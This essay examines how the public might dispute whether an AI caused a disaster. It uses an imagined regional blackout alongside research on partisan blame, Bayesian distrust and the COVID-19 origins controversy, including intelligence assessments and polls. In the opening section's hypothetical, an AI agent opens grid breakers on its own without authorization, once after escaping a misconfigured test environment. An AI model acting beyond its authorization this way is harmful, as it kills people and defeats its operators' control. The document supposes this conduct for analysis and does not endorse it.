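# Would the public agree that an AI caused a disaster? Disputed causes and partisan division

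## Cause, blame and the four explanations of an AI disaster

After a disaster, governments, companies and journalists say what caused it, and part of the public may reject their explanations. People have argued for years over where COVID-19 came from and who carried out certain large cyberattacks, and opinion in several of these disputes has followed party lines. AI systems can now operate computers for hours with little supervision, so people could have the same kind of argument about whether an AI system caused a future disaster. These arguments are about attribution. An attribution is a claim about who or what caused an event, made with a stated or implied level of confidence. People may reject an attribution even when the evidence for it is good, and those who accept it may still disagree about what follows from it.

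### One blackout, four explanations

Suppose that one January the electricity fails across a region of four million people. The pumps that supply drinking water stop a few hours later. Engineers need six days to restore both, and by then several hundred people have died, some of cold, some in hospitals without power. Logs at the grid operator show a burst of valid commands that opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Nobody claims responsibility. The operator had recently put part of its network under the control of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer by itself.

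Investigators could reach for four explanations:

- A rogue AI did it. An AI system caused the harm by acting in ways that neither its developer nor its user directed or authorized. The operator's agent, at work on some routine job, sent the commands on its own.
- It was human misuse. A person or non-state group deliberately used an AI system as a tool, as when a criminal gang has a model find a way into the network and then demands a ransom.
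- It was a foreign attack. Another state deliberately caused the harm, with or without AI.
- It was an accident. Nobody intended the harm, and error, faulty design or misconfiguration explains it. A bad software update would do.

The four explanations can overlap. For example, engineers might test an agent in what they believe is a sealed copy of the power network, but one setting is wrong, and the agent reaches the real substations and opens the breakers without anybody's authorization. The engineers had an accident, and the agent also fits the definition of a rogue AI. Two people could agree on all of this and still give opposite answers to a pollster who asked them to choose between "AI" and "accident". Similarly, a foreign intelligence service might steal an agent and aim it at one substation, only for the agent to shut down forty. A disaster caused by a gang that its government tolerates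 would fall somewhere between human misuse and foreign attack.

Attackers can also use a false flag, an operation designed to make someone else appear responsible. For example, a state that wanted to hide its part in the blackout could plant log entries that point to the operator's own agent.

### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about the blackout may disagree about what happened, who or what caused it, who is to blame, or what should be done. They tend to shift from one of these questions to another, though answering one rarely settles the others.

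An account of what happened covers deaths, times and broken equipment. Everyone might agree that commands sent over the network opened the breakers at 2:14 in the morning and still disagree about who sent them. The logs may show the AI agent's account, but an intruder with the agent's password would leave the same entry. Attribution can be more or less certain. Intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the evidence behind it. An agency that names a rogue AI with low confidence is making a much weaker claim than one that does so with high confidence, even if the headlines are the same.

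Blame is the judgment that someone is answerable for a harm, and people can dispute it even after they agree on the cause. If everyone accepts that the agent sent the commands, some will blame the company that trained it, while others will blame the manager who connected it to the substations, the regulator who allowed the connection, or the president who appointed the regulator. An AI system is an awkward target for blame because nobody can vote it out of office or send it to prison. A finding of foreign attack largely identifies a culprit, whereas a finding of rogue AI leaves most of the dispute over blame unresolved. People who agree that the developer is to blame may still disagree about the response, which could range from a fine to a ban.

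### Blame after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Louisiana coast in August 2005, and the slow, disorganized response became a national scandal. Nobody disputed that the hurricane had happened, but in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 74% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats approved of the response of President George W. Bush, a Republican. The partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer, was 57 points. When the Pew Research Center asked whether Bush could have done more to speed up aid, 85% of Democrats and 71% of independents said he could have, while Republicans on balance thought he had done all he could.

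Polls like these cannot show that party loyalty changed anyone's judgment about the hurricane. Republicans already liked Bush and Democrats did not, so answers about his response partly reflect that general feeling.

Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo got around the problem with an experiment published in 2008. According to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a data description from the terrorism research consortium START, the survey ran online in May 2006 with a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults. The researchers sampled the whole country because people everywhere had formed a view of the officials' competence. Each respondent ranked seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. Some respondents saw the official's party next to each name, others saw the job title, and others saw both.

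Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, even though every respondent was judging the same events in New Orleans. Job titles instead led respondents to make more principled judgments, closer to the officials' actual duties. Each version had only a small number of respondents, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than any estimate of their size.

Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, looked more closely at the job titles. Republicans and Democrats held opposing general views about federalism, the division of powers between Washington and the states. But when they learned which jobs the officials in the Katrina response held, both groups changed whom they blamed in the same direction, and the gap between them did not widen. This suggests that in the imagined blackout, a plain account of who had authority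 over the agent's access to the substations might narrow the dispute over blame, at least among people who hear it before they learn whose appointee the regulator was.

### Politicians as guides

Most people learn about a disaster while politicians are already explaining it. Those explanations can act as elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures about what their supporters should think. After Katrina, politicians in Washington blamed the state government for the failed response. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that this attempt succeeded, though how well depended on what people already believed. People who followed the news coverage more closely were also more likely to say the state had failed.

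Cues from party leaders can also close a partisan gap. *Perceiving the Unobservable* (Bisgaard 2016) describes a Danish case that Bisgaard studied with Rune Slothuus. Until the spring of 2010, the center-right government did not treat the budget deficit as a problem, and its supporters worried about the deficit less than opposition supporters did. On May 18 the government launched a package of spending cuts and began to call the deficit the chief problem to combat. A survey already under way questioned the same people twice before the change and three times after it. Government supporters adopted their leaders' new position, and the partisan gap almost disappeared. A later experiment, conducted under a center-left government, randomly assigned 417 Danes to see different parties' messages and produced the same pattern.

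So the size of a partisan gap depends partly on what politicians say. If the leaders of both parties accepted that a rogue AI had caused the blackout, many of their supporters probably would too. If one leader called the finding a cover-up, that leader's supporters would be much less likely to accept it on the same evidence.

### Agreement on the facts, division over responsibility

Leaders might agree on the cause, or the evidence might be too plain to deny. The best evidence on what would happen then comes from Martin Bisgaard, a political scientist at Aarhus University, although it concerns economies rather than the usual kinds of disaster.

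Bisgaard's 2015 study used monthly British surveys from 2004 to 2010, when the Labour Party governed. In September 2007 customers rushed to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock, which for many Britons was the first sign of the coming financial crisis. Before the run, Labour supporters rated the economy more favourably than Conservative supporters did. As the crisis deepened, both groups came to say that the economy had got worse, and the gap between them disappeared. But they moved apart when asked what affected the British economy most. Conservative supporters became more likely to choose the British government, and Labour supporters became less likely to. The study drew on more than 18,000 answers about responsibility and more than 32,000 about the state of the economy.

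A time series like this can't rule out that the split came from the cues of British politicians, who were talking about the crisis throughout. Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, therefore ran four experiments. Three were in Denmark, with 796, 653 and 499 participants, and one was in the United States, with 1,310. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to read good or bad news about economic growth. Government and opposition supporters revised their view of the economy in the same way, even when the news was awkward for their own party. But they then credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure. They assigned credit and blame in a similar way when they explained the state of the economy in their own words, without any prompt to think about the government.

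The American participants also rated arguments, including one that President Obama was responsible for the economy because a president can easily raise or lower government spending. Democrats rated this argument markedly better when the economy looked good than when it looked bad, and Republicans did the reverse. Giving people credible arguments about responsibility did little to reduce their disagreement, because they judged the arguments by whether the conclusions suited their party.

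Bisgaard reads this as motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's loyalties or wishes. He also raises a rival explanation. Voters who sincerely believe the president is competent have reason to credit him with growth and to look elsewhere for the cause of a slump, even if they have no wish to protect him. Bisgaard thinks the ratings of the arguments count against this explanation, but they may not. If people are already convinced that the president manages the economy well, good figures make it more plausible to them that his spending decisions are driving the economy, and bad figures make it less so. One result from the Danish experiments even favors the rival explanation. Supporters of left-wing parties outside the center-left coalition had no party in office to defend, yet they assigned responsibility much as the coalition's own voters did.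 They may well have expected a left-leaning government to do a good job.

Whichever explanation is right, the pattern clearly applies to the blackout. The president's supporters and opponents could all accept that a rogue AI opened the breakers, but opponents would blame the administration for lax oversight, while supporters would blame the company or the previous administration. A pollster who asked only about the cause would report a consensus and miss the disagreement over blame.

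In one respect, the comparison probably understates how much the public would disagree about an AI disaster. Participants in these experiments had only to accept a growth figure. After the blackout, the public would have to accept a forensic judgment that an AI, an unfamiliar kind of culprit, caused it. People could therefore disagree about the cause as well as who was to blame.

### When a survey answer is not a belief

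Some of the partisan division in polls may come from people who give answers they don't believe to show support for their side. This is called expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

A poll about Hurricane Katrina shows how hard it can be to tell what people believe from whom they blame. In 2013 the firm Public Policy Polling asked Louisiana Republicans whether Bush or Barack Obama was more to blame for the poor federal response. Salon's *More Louisiana GOPers blame Obama for Katrina than Bush* (2013) reported that 29% chose Obama, 28% chose Bush and 44% were unsure. Obama was a little-known senator when the hurricane struck and was not elected president until more than three years later. The 29% may have been confused about dates, or they may have wanted to insult a president they disliked. iMediaEthics' *Democratic Pollster Discovers Ignorant Republicans* argued that the pollster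 knew Obama was not to blame and included his name to trick people. The criticism is fair, because a question with an absurd option tells us little about what anyone believes.

Small payments for correct answers shrink partisan gaps on factual questions, which suggests that some people answer out of party loyalty rather than belief. But a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* cautions that nobody really understands why surveys exaggerate partisan bias. Respondents may be lying, or biased reasoning may distort their answers as they form them.

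### How distrust alone can divide people

The usual explanations for a public split over a cause are loyalty, cues and cheerleading. People who have no loyalties and reason correctly can also split if they differ in how much they trust the source.

Suppose three groups hear about the blackout, and each initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI caused it. Officials then publish a report that names a rogue AI as the cause. How far each group should change its estimate depends on how likely it thinks officials were to publish such a report if a rogue AI caused the blackout, and how likely if one did not.

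The trusting group thinks there is a 90% chance that officials would blame a rogue AI if one was responsible, and a 10% chance if not. The doubtful group also says 90% if an AI was responsible, but it says 80% even if one wasn't, because it thinks officials are under pressure to name a culprit. The suspicious group expects officials to lie. It puts the chance at only 50% if an AI was responsible, because officials might well hide the fact to protect a favored company, and at 80% if the true cause was years of neglected maintenance, because an AI would be a convenient scapegoat.

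Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives each group's new belief. For the trusting group, the calculation is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 90%. The calculation for the other two groups is the same, but with their own estimates.

| Group | Chance of the report if a rogue AI did it | Chance of the report if not | Belief before | Belief after |
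|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Doubtful | 90% | 80% | 50% | about 53% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 80% | 50% | about 38% |

The suspicious group has moved away from the official conclusion because officials announced it. It made no arithmetic mistake and had no stake in the answer. If distrust of the government follows party lines, as it easily might when one party holds the presidency, a pollster would find a large partisan gap and might wrongly attribute it to motivated reasoning.

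The report's effect on belief depends on the ratio between the two estimates, which is 9 for the trusting group, about 1.1 for the doubtful group and about 0.6 for the suspicious group. A ratio below 1 lowers belief, so more evidence from the same source can make the division worse. If officials published a second report with the same conclusion, based on separate work, and nobody's estimates changed, the trusting group would rise to 99% and the suspicious group would fall to 28%. If the second report came instead from a body that all three groups trusted as much as the trusting group trusts officials, the trusting group would again reach 99%, but the doubtful group would reach 91% and the suspicious group would rise to 85%. The gap between the trusting and suspicious groups, 52 points after the first report, would shrink to 14.

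Formal work on disagreement supports the general point. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) presents a model in which members of a community share unbiased evidence and still polarize, and it notes that several modelers have shown how people can rationally update in opposite directions on the same evidence. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) treats distrust as doubt about whether the reported evidence is real. A listener averages what they would believe if the evidence were real and what they would believe if it were not, weighting each by how likely that case seems. With the trusting group's estimates, those two beliefs are 90% and 10%. A listener who is 80% sure that the evidence is real ends at 74%, one who is 50% sure stays at 50%, and one who is 30% sure drops to 34%.

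In that model, listeners trust a speaker less the further apart their beliefs already are. People who disagree about one report therefore put less trust in each other's evidence about the next, which can reinforce the division.

Correct reasoning can explain only some lasting disagreements. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) examines which lasting divisions could arise among people who update properly on public information about several issues at once. Their disagreement on each issue taken separately can last, but certain disagreements about combinations of issues are impossible or short-lived, so finding that those persist would point to something other than Bayesian reasoning. In the blackout, the groups could stay permanently divided over whether the AI was at fault, and also over whether the operator was. A lasting and simultaneous split over "both were at fault" and "neither was" would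 be harder to attribute to correct reasoning.

But distrust may itself be motivated. In the experiment behind *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people guessed the answers to factual questions and then received news that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. They trusted the news more when it favored their party. The half who were allowed to guess again also followed the pro-party news more, apparently because they trusted it more. Someone who saw only their final answers could have mistaken them for honest Bayesians with different views of the source. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a study that assigned people to teams at random, so that earlier knowledge would not differ between teams. People still accepted information more readily when it suited their team. So motivation does affect what people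 believe, although distrust can produce the same disagreement without it.

An article in BSoE Insights, a publication of the Berlin School of Economics, suggests that the difference between motivated reasoning and rational learning may matter little in practice, because who speaks affects what people learn under either account. But the difference seems to matter for anyone planning an inquiry into the blackout. People who only distrust the government would listen to an investigator they respected, while those unwilling to accept the report's conclusion would stop respecting the investigator once it was published.

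## COVID-19: what the investigations found

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came to light in December 2019, when people in Wuhan, China, fell ill. Investigators still disagree about how the first patient caught it. One possibility is natural spillover, in which an infected animal passes a virus to someone who farms, hunts, sells or buys animals. Another is a research-related incident, in which a scientist catches a virus in a laboratory or while collecting samples for one. Nobody has found such an animal or scientist. In 2020 prominent scientists dismissed the laboratory explanation. US intelligence agencies later called it plausible, and in 2025 the White House announced it as fact, though little public evidence for it had emerged since 2020.

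### What "lab leak" can mean

People use "lab leak" for several different events, which the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* treats separately. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, declassified the assessment in 2021. Under the assessment's definitions, a researcher catching a wholly natural virus from a bat in a cave would count as a laboratory-associated incident, even if the virus had never been inside a laboratory. ODNI (2023) updated the agencies' conclusions in a second declassified report.

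| Possible origin | What would have happened | What US agencies concluded by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | An animal infected someone in the course of farming, hunting or trade | Plausible |
| Natural virus, research incident | A researcher caught an unaltered virus from an animal or a sample | Plausible |
| Laboratory-adapted virus | Researchers passed a virus through animals or cells until it mutated, and it escaped | Most said no, some could not tell |
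| Engineered virus | Researchers edited a virus's genome, and the result escaped | Almost all said no |
| Biological weapon | China developed the virus to do harm | All said no |

Someone could have deliberately released the virus even if nobody had designed it as a weapon. But the agencies judged in 2021 that Chinese officials probably did not know about the virus before the outbreak, which is hard to reconcile with an attack.

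An agency can therefore believe that the virus came from a laboratory and also that nobody made it. Politicians often blur this distinction. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and the Trump administration say the virus leaked "either accidentally or intentionally". *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing* (Gungor, 2026) reported that Paul has also called the pandemic "man-made". Of the four explanations for the imagined blackout, an accidental leak corresponds to an accident and a deliberate release to a foreign attack, so a person who accepts "lab leak" without asking which kind has not yet chosen between the two.

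### The market

Several workers at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market fell ill in late December 2019, and the authorities closed it on January 1. Traders in the city's markets had sold dozens of species, including live raccoon dogs, which can catch SARS-CoV-2. The coronaviruses that caused two earlier outbreaks, SARS and MERS, came from animals. Intelligence analysts who favored spillover from animals argued that hunters, farmers and merchants have far more contact with wild animals than a few researchers do.

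The scientific case for a market origin grew stronger after the 2021 assessment. Two 2022 studies in *Science* mapped the earliest known cases and found a bull's-eye pattern centered on the market, according to Michigan Public. The researchers argued that a laboratory outbreak would have spread outward from the laboratory instead. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an outbreak would produce the market cluster by coincidence. A 2024 paper in *Cell* by Worobey and other scientists analyzed genetic samples and placed the virus and animals susceptible to it in the same small part of the market.

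But no one has found an infected animal at the market. Traces of a raccoon dog beside traces of the virus show only that both were present, and an infected shopper could have left the virus. Analysts who favor spillover reply that scientists often take years to find the animal source of an outbreak, and sometimes never find it. Farmers and traders may also have slaughtered any infected animals before anyone tested them.

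Critics also question the case data. Chinese officials included a link to the market in their early definition of a case, so doctors were more likely to identify patients who had been there. Some early patients had no known link to the market, and by 2021 some scientists and Chinese officials thought it might have spread an outbreak that began elsewhere. The 2022 mapping partly answers these objections, because patients with no reported link to the market also lived close to it. Still, Worobey's 1 in 10,000 figure holds only if the recorded cases are representative of those doctors missed, and the records came from the Chinese government.

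### The Wuhan Institute of Virology

The laboratory explanation also begins with a coincidence. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where the virology institute probably keeps one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. As of 2021, the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 came from bats in Yunnan, a different province, and the institute's researchers had been bringing samples from there to Wuhan.

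Some of their work was risky. According to ODNI's 2023 report, they had known since 2017 that SARS-like coronaviruses could infect humans directly, but as of January 2019 they were experimenting with these viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four containment levels. They had also combined parts of different coronaviruses, and a student's 2017 dissertation demonstrated a way to alter them without leaving a trace. The lack of visible editing in SARS-CoV-2 is therefore weaker evidence against engineering than it might seem, and in 2021 most agencies judged with only low confidence that nobody had engineered the virus.

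Supporters of an engineered origin point to the furin cleavage site, a short region of the virus's spike protein that enhances infection. No known virus in the same subgenus has one in that position. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Paul said that a genetic feature of the virus matched a 2018 research proposal, which he called a "smoking gun". He said reviewers had rejected the proposal as too dangerous. A proposal makes an engineered origin less far-fetched because it shows that researchers had considered the experiment, but it doesn't show that they did it after the rejection. More distantly related coronaviruses have similar sites in the same position, so the feature could also have arisen when two natural viruses exchanged genetic material.

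The biggest gap in the laboratory case is that the agencies have no indication that the institute held SARS-CoV-2, or anything close enough to be its ancestor, before the outbreak. An ancestor would probably need to be more than 99% similar. The institute's best-known candidate, a bat virus called RaTG13, is 96.2% similar, and the closest relative known by 2023, BANAL-52, is 96.8%. By comparison, humans and chimpanzees are about 99% similar. The agencies also don't know of a specific accident. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in the fall of 2019, but their symptoms were also consistent with colds and allergies, and the agencies concluded that the illnesses supported neither explanation.

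This gap counts less against a leak if the institute's disclosures are incomplete. Its researchers collected eight other coronaviruses from a Yunnan mine in 2015 and did not fully disclose them until 2021. They could also have caught a virus they had never sequenced, in which case no record of it would exist.

A separate dispute concerns American funding of virus research in China. CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026) explains that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which used some of the money to work with a Chinese laboratory on bat coronaviruses. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute until 2022, denied that it had paid for "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. The term can mean any work that gives a virus new abilities, but Fauci used it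 only for experiments that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous to people. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a summary by the Republican-led House panel that questioned him in 2024, cites a former acting NIH director who said the agency had funded gain-of-function research. Fauci maintains that the bat viruses in those experiments could not have become SARS-CoV-2. If he is right, settling the definition would help people judge his honesty and the NIH's decisions, but would not show where the pandemic began.

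### What China has not supplied

The same missing records weaken the case for both explanations. In 2021 US intelligence analysts said they needed clinical samples from the earliest patients and details of where those patients had worked and which animals they had handled. They also wanted data on the animals at the Huanan market and three other Wuhan markets, and on farms and wildlife in the surrounding province.

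Investigators also lack laboratory records. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens (SAGO) wrote in 2025 that it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak. The Wuhan institute may have some of it. According to ODNI's 2023 report, US intelligence agencies believe the institute keeps blood samples and health records for its laboratory staff. Institute officials told the WHO that every staff sample had tested negative for antibodies to the virus, but outsiders would need the samples to check this.

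China limited where the WHO's investigators could go, and in July 2021 it rejected the WHO's plan for further study. Chinese officials promoted the theory that the virus had arrived on imported frozen food, which US analysts considered extremely unlikely. They also spread allegations that the United States had created the virus.

The US agencies thought this conduct partly reflected Beijing's own uncertainty about what an investigation would find and its frustration at political pressure. Many people take it as a sign of guilt, but if Chinese officials would have withheld the records whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, withholding them is not evidence for either origin. After the blackout, the grid operator and the AI's developer would similarly hold the most useful logs, and either might refuse to release them for reasons unrelated to the cause.

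### What "low confidence" means

An intelligence judgment can have both a likelihood, such as "probably" or "almost certainly", and a confidence level. NIU (2024), a research paper from the National Intelligence University, gives the invented example of a low-confidence forecast that one country "almost certainly will invade" another tomorrow. Analysts might reach such a judgment from a single alarming report by an untested source. The Washington Times (2025) explained that a low confidence rating on COVID-19 meant the evidence was inconclusive or contradictory. An agency can honestly call an explanation "most likely" on that basis, but one good new document might change its judgment.

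President Joe Biden received the results of a 90-day intelligence review in August 2021. ODNI released the main findings on August 27 and the longer declassified text on October 29, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*. In one exercise, analysts from across the agencies checked each piece of intelligence against both explanations. Most of it fitted both, and they did not find the rest credible. The agencies disagreed largely because they weighed the same reports and gaps differently.

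| Date | Favored natural spillover | Favored a research-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | One agency (the FBI), moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | The Council and four agencies | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | The Council and four agencies | FBI, Energy Department and CIA (CIA with low confidence) | One agency, by subtraction |

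The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts within ODNI, set out the intelligence agencies' positions in a memo dated January 17, 2025. ODNI released it in June 2026, after the nonprofit newsroom U.S. Right to Know sued under the Freedom of Information Act. ODNI's cover letter (2026) shows that seven other departments and agencies withheld parts of the two released documents. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* quotes the legible passages. The CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position", while four agencies and the Council still favored a natural origin. All the agencies considered both explanations plausible. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the redactions hide which agencies, which judgments and what they had learned.

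The number of agencies favoring a natural origin stayed the same for more than three years. The agencies that changed position went from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin, and the CIA did so without new intelligence. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the Biden administration and its CIA director, William Burns, had asked for the assessment. John Ratcliffe, President Donald Trump's choice as director, took office on January 23, 2025, and had it released two days later.

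### How the confidence level disappeared

CBS put the CIA's "low confidence" rating in its headline. Two other reports gave it only in the text: FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) and *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025), from the news digest of ASCP, a society of pathologists. Neither headline was false, but a person who read only the headline would have learned which way the CIA leaned and not how weak its evidence was.

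The government itself then dropped the uncertainty. In April 2025 it replaced some official pages of COVID-19 information with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), whose full title includes "The True Origins of Covid-19". In a letter dated June 16, 2026, ODNI released the Council's memo, which recorded that the agencies were still divided. Two days later Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, published a large set of declassified records under the heading ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The announcement stated a laboratory origin as fact and gave no confidence level. Çebi Demir (2026) noted in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that US agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified the documents.

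After three years of work, the 27 members of SAGO, a WHO advisory group, reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. They also wrote that the origin would remain "inconclusive" until more data arrived. Quoting only the finding on spillover can make the matter sound settled, while quoting only "inconclusive" can make spillover and a laboratory accident sound equally well supported. There is more direct public evidence for spillover, but a laboratory accident remains possible.

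### The early dismissal

In March 2020 the biologist Kristian Andersen and colleagues published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a paper that argued against a laboratory origin. Health officials cited it repeatedly, and many people came to regard the laboratory explanation as a conspiracy theory.

Some government analysts were taking the possibility of a lab leak more seriously in private. U.S. Right to Know's *Defense Intelligence Agency considered lab leak scenario in March 2020* describes records of that agency's early interest. In an email exchange from the same month, which ODNI released in 2026, one official could not imagine that Chinese scientists were not doing gain-of-function work, but thought an escape from a high-containment laboratory "would be extraordinary". The official urged the agencies to be thorough. Doubting an escape was reasonable at the time, but the official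 assumed that the work took place under high containment, and ODNI later reported that some of it had not.

In May 2020 two Defense Intelligence Agency scientists wrote a critique of the *Proximal Origin* paper, which became public when a newspaper obtained it in 2023. Fauci told Congress in 2024 that a lab leak was possible and that the idea was not a conspiracy theory. He says he was always open to both explanations, though he thinks the evidence favors a natural origin. Before the 2026 hearing, Paul released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary and claimed that Fauci had told the country a different story from the one he told himself. According to CityNews, however, Fauci had already described some of the early uncertainty recorded in the diary in his 2024 memoir and in interviews.

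The premature dismissal gives people a reason to expect that scientists would play down a leak if one had happened, although it does not make a leak more likely. People with that expectation will learn less from the next scientific paper that favors the market, even a much better one. Worobey's studies appeared two years after many people had formed that view.

### Secrecy and reversals

Intelligence agencies must protect their sources, but redactions can make readers suspicious. Republicans, then the minority on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in 2022 that omissions from the declassified assessment had "likely skewed the public's understanding of key issues". Congress voted unanimously in 2023 to require the declassification of intelligence on links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. ODNI responded with a short report and a classified annex.

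James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on Gabbard's review, accused CIA managers of overriding analysts who favored a laboratory origin. Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent his written testimony of May 13 to the CIA's director and called the conduct he described deeply troubling. Erdman testified that in August 2021 the CIA changed its assessment from a laboratory incident to no consensus within a few days. He said that in late 2022 eight of the ten analysts on a new review favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, but managers without their expertise replaced that conclusion with a statement that "we may never precisely know" where the virus came from. He also said that senior leaders told the analysts in November 2024 that they had to choose.

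Erdman gave this account under oath, and it includes dates and vote counts that documents could confirm. But parts of it come from other whistleblowers, and he said the CIA had refused to hand over records that might explain the changes. Even if he is right, managers suppressed a low-confidence conclusion. As an assessment of the evidence, it was close to the statement that replaced it, though it would have led to very different headlines.

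The CIA's changes of position gave both sides a reason to distrust it. People who believe Erdman have reason to doubt the agency's neutrality in 2023, while those who found that neutrality sensible may doubt the 2025 shift because it rested on old intelligence and became public just after a new president's appointee took over. Burns's role in starting the assessment counts against a purely political explanation, but if leaders ordered the agency to choose a position, as Erdman claims, the evidence probably did not determine the timing.

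Erdman also alleged that in 2021 Fauci had steered the agencies toward experts funded by his institute. Many of the relevant experts did have grants or reputations at stake, so investigators could hardly have avoided all of them. Investigators of the blackout would have the same problem, since the people who best understood the AI agent would probably work for the company that built it.

### The Senate hearing

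Fauci appeared before Paul's committee on July 29, 2026, and refused to answer more than 100 questions. Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026) reported that he invoked his right against self-incrimination even when a senator asked him what day it was. Biden had pardoned him in January 2025 to protect him from politically motivated prosecution. The pardon doesn't cover later conduct, so a prosecutor could still charge him over new testimony.

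Fauci's silence was poor evidence about the virus, because a lawyer might advise silence to an innocent client as well as a guilty one. Republicans treated it as an admission, while Democrats called the hearing a partisan exercise. More than 150 scientists had signed a letter in his defense beforehand, and in 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee had found no evidence linking him to wrongdoing. On August 6 the Senate Homeland Security committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress. Gary Peters, its top Democrat, objected that the resolution would produce no new information (WUSF, *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress*, 2026).

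According to the Council's memo, the intelligence agencies were planning in January 2025 to set up a panel of outside experts to conduct an independent study of the pandemic's origins. The panel might have persuaded people who no longer believed the agencies, if both parties had accepted its members and China had given it the missing records. U.S. Right to Know could not tell from the memo whether the panel was ever created.

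## COVID-19: what the public came to believe

Investigators never settled where SARS-CoV-2 came from, but most Americans formed an opinion. From 2021 onward, more of them blamed a laboratory in China than an infected animal, and in nearly every survey Republicans blamed a laboratory far more often than Democrats did. The exception is a well-known poll from June 2021, which found the two parties only 7 points apart, although another poll that month found a gap of 38 points.

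### Six years of polls

Pew Research Center conducted the first large survey in March 2020. *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020) reported that 29% of adults thought someone had most likely created the virus in a laboratory, while 43% thought it had come about naturally and a quarter were unsure. The laboratory answer covered only a virus created there, so people who suspected that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan had no good option.

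In May 2020, YouGov asked about a broader statement, that the virus originated in a laboratory in China. YouGov (2021) reported that 49% of Americans thought this true in 2020 and 58% a year later. YouGov (2023) gave 54% for May 2020, so the rise may have been smaller. Gigafact's *Do recent polls find that more Americans have come to believe that* (2021), a fact-check, showed a much larger rise, partly because it compared Pew's 29% with figures of 46% to 58% from polls that asked broader questions.

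Interest grew after President Biden ordered his intelligence review in late May 2021. The Washington Times (2021) reported a survey by the polling firm TIPP, and Townhall's *Poll Finds Majority of Democrats Believe Virus Came From Wuhan Laboratory* (2021) reported one by Politico and Harvard. Morning Consult asked about the origin four times and reported the results in *As COVID-19 Origins Get Another Look* (2021), *Amid U.S., WHO Probes Into Pandemic’s Origins, Lab Leak Theory Backed* (2021), *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* and *National Tracking Poll #2303198* (2023). Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* reported YouGov's figures for 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) reported how many people suspected a cover-up by American officials, which is a separate question from the virus's origin.

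| Survey | People asked | Answer counted (exact wording in quotation marks) | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 10–16, 2020 | 8,914 | Most likely created in a lab | 37% | 21% | 16 |
| YouGov, May 2020 | not stated | True that it originated in a laboratory in China | 72% | 33% | 39 |
| TIPP, May 26–28, 2021 | 1,305 | Developed in a lab | 63% | 32% | 31 |
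| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2021 | 1,500 | True that it originated in a laboratory in China | 77% | 43% | 34 |
| Morning Consult, June 4–7, 2021 | 2,200 | "spilled from a virology laboratory in Wuhan, China" | 70% | 32% | 38 |
| Politico–Harvard, June 22–27, 2021 | 1,009 | "A laboratory leak in China" | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Morning Consult, August 2021 | 2,200 | As in June | 70% | 32% | 38 |
| Morning Consult, February 24–26, 2023 | 2,201 | As in June 2021 | about 67% | 32% | about 35 |
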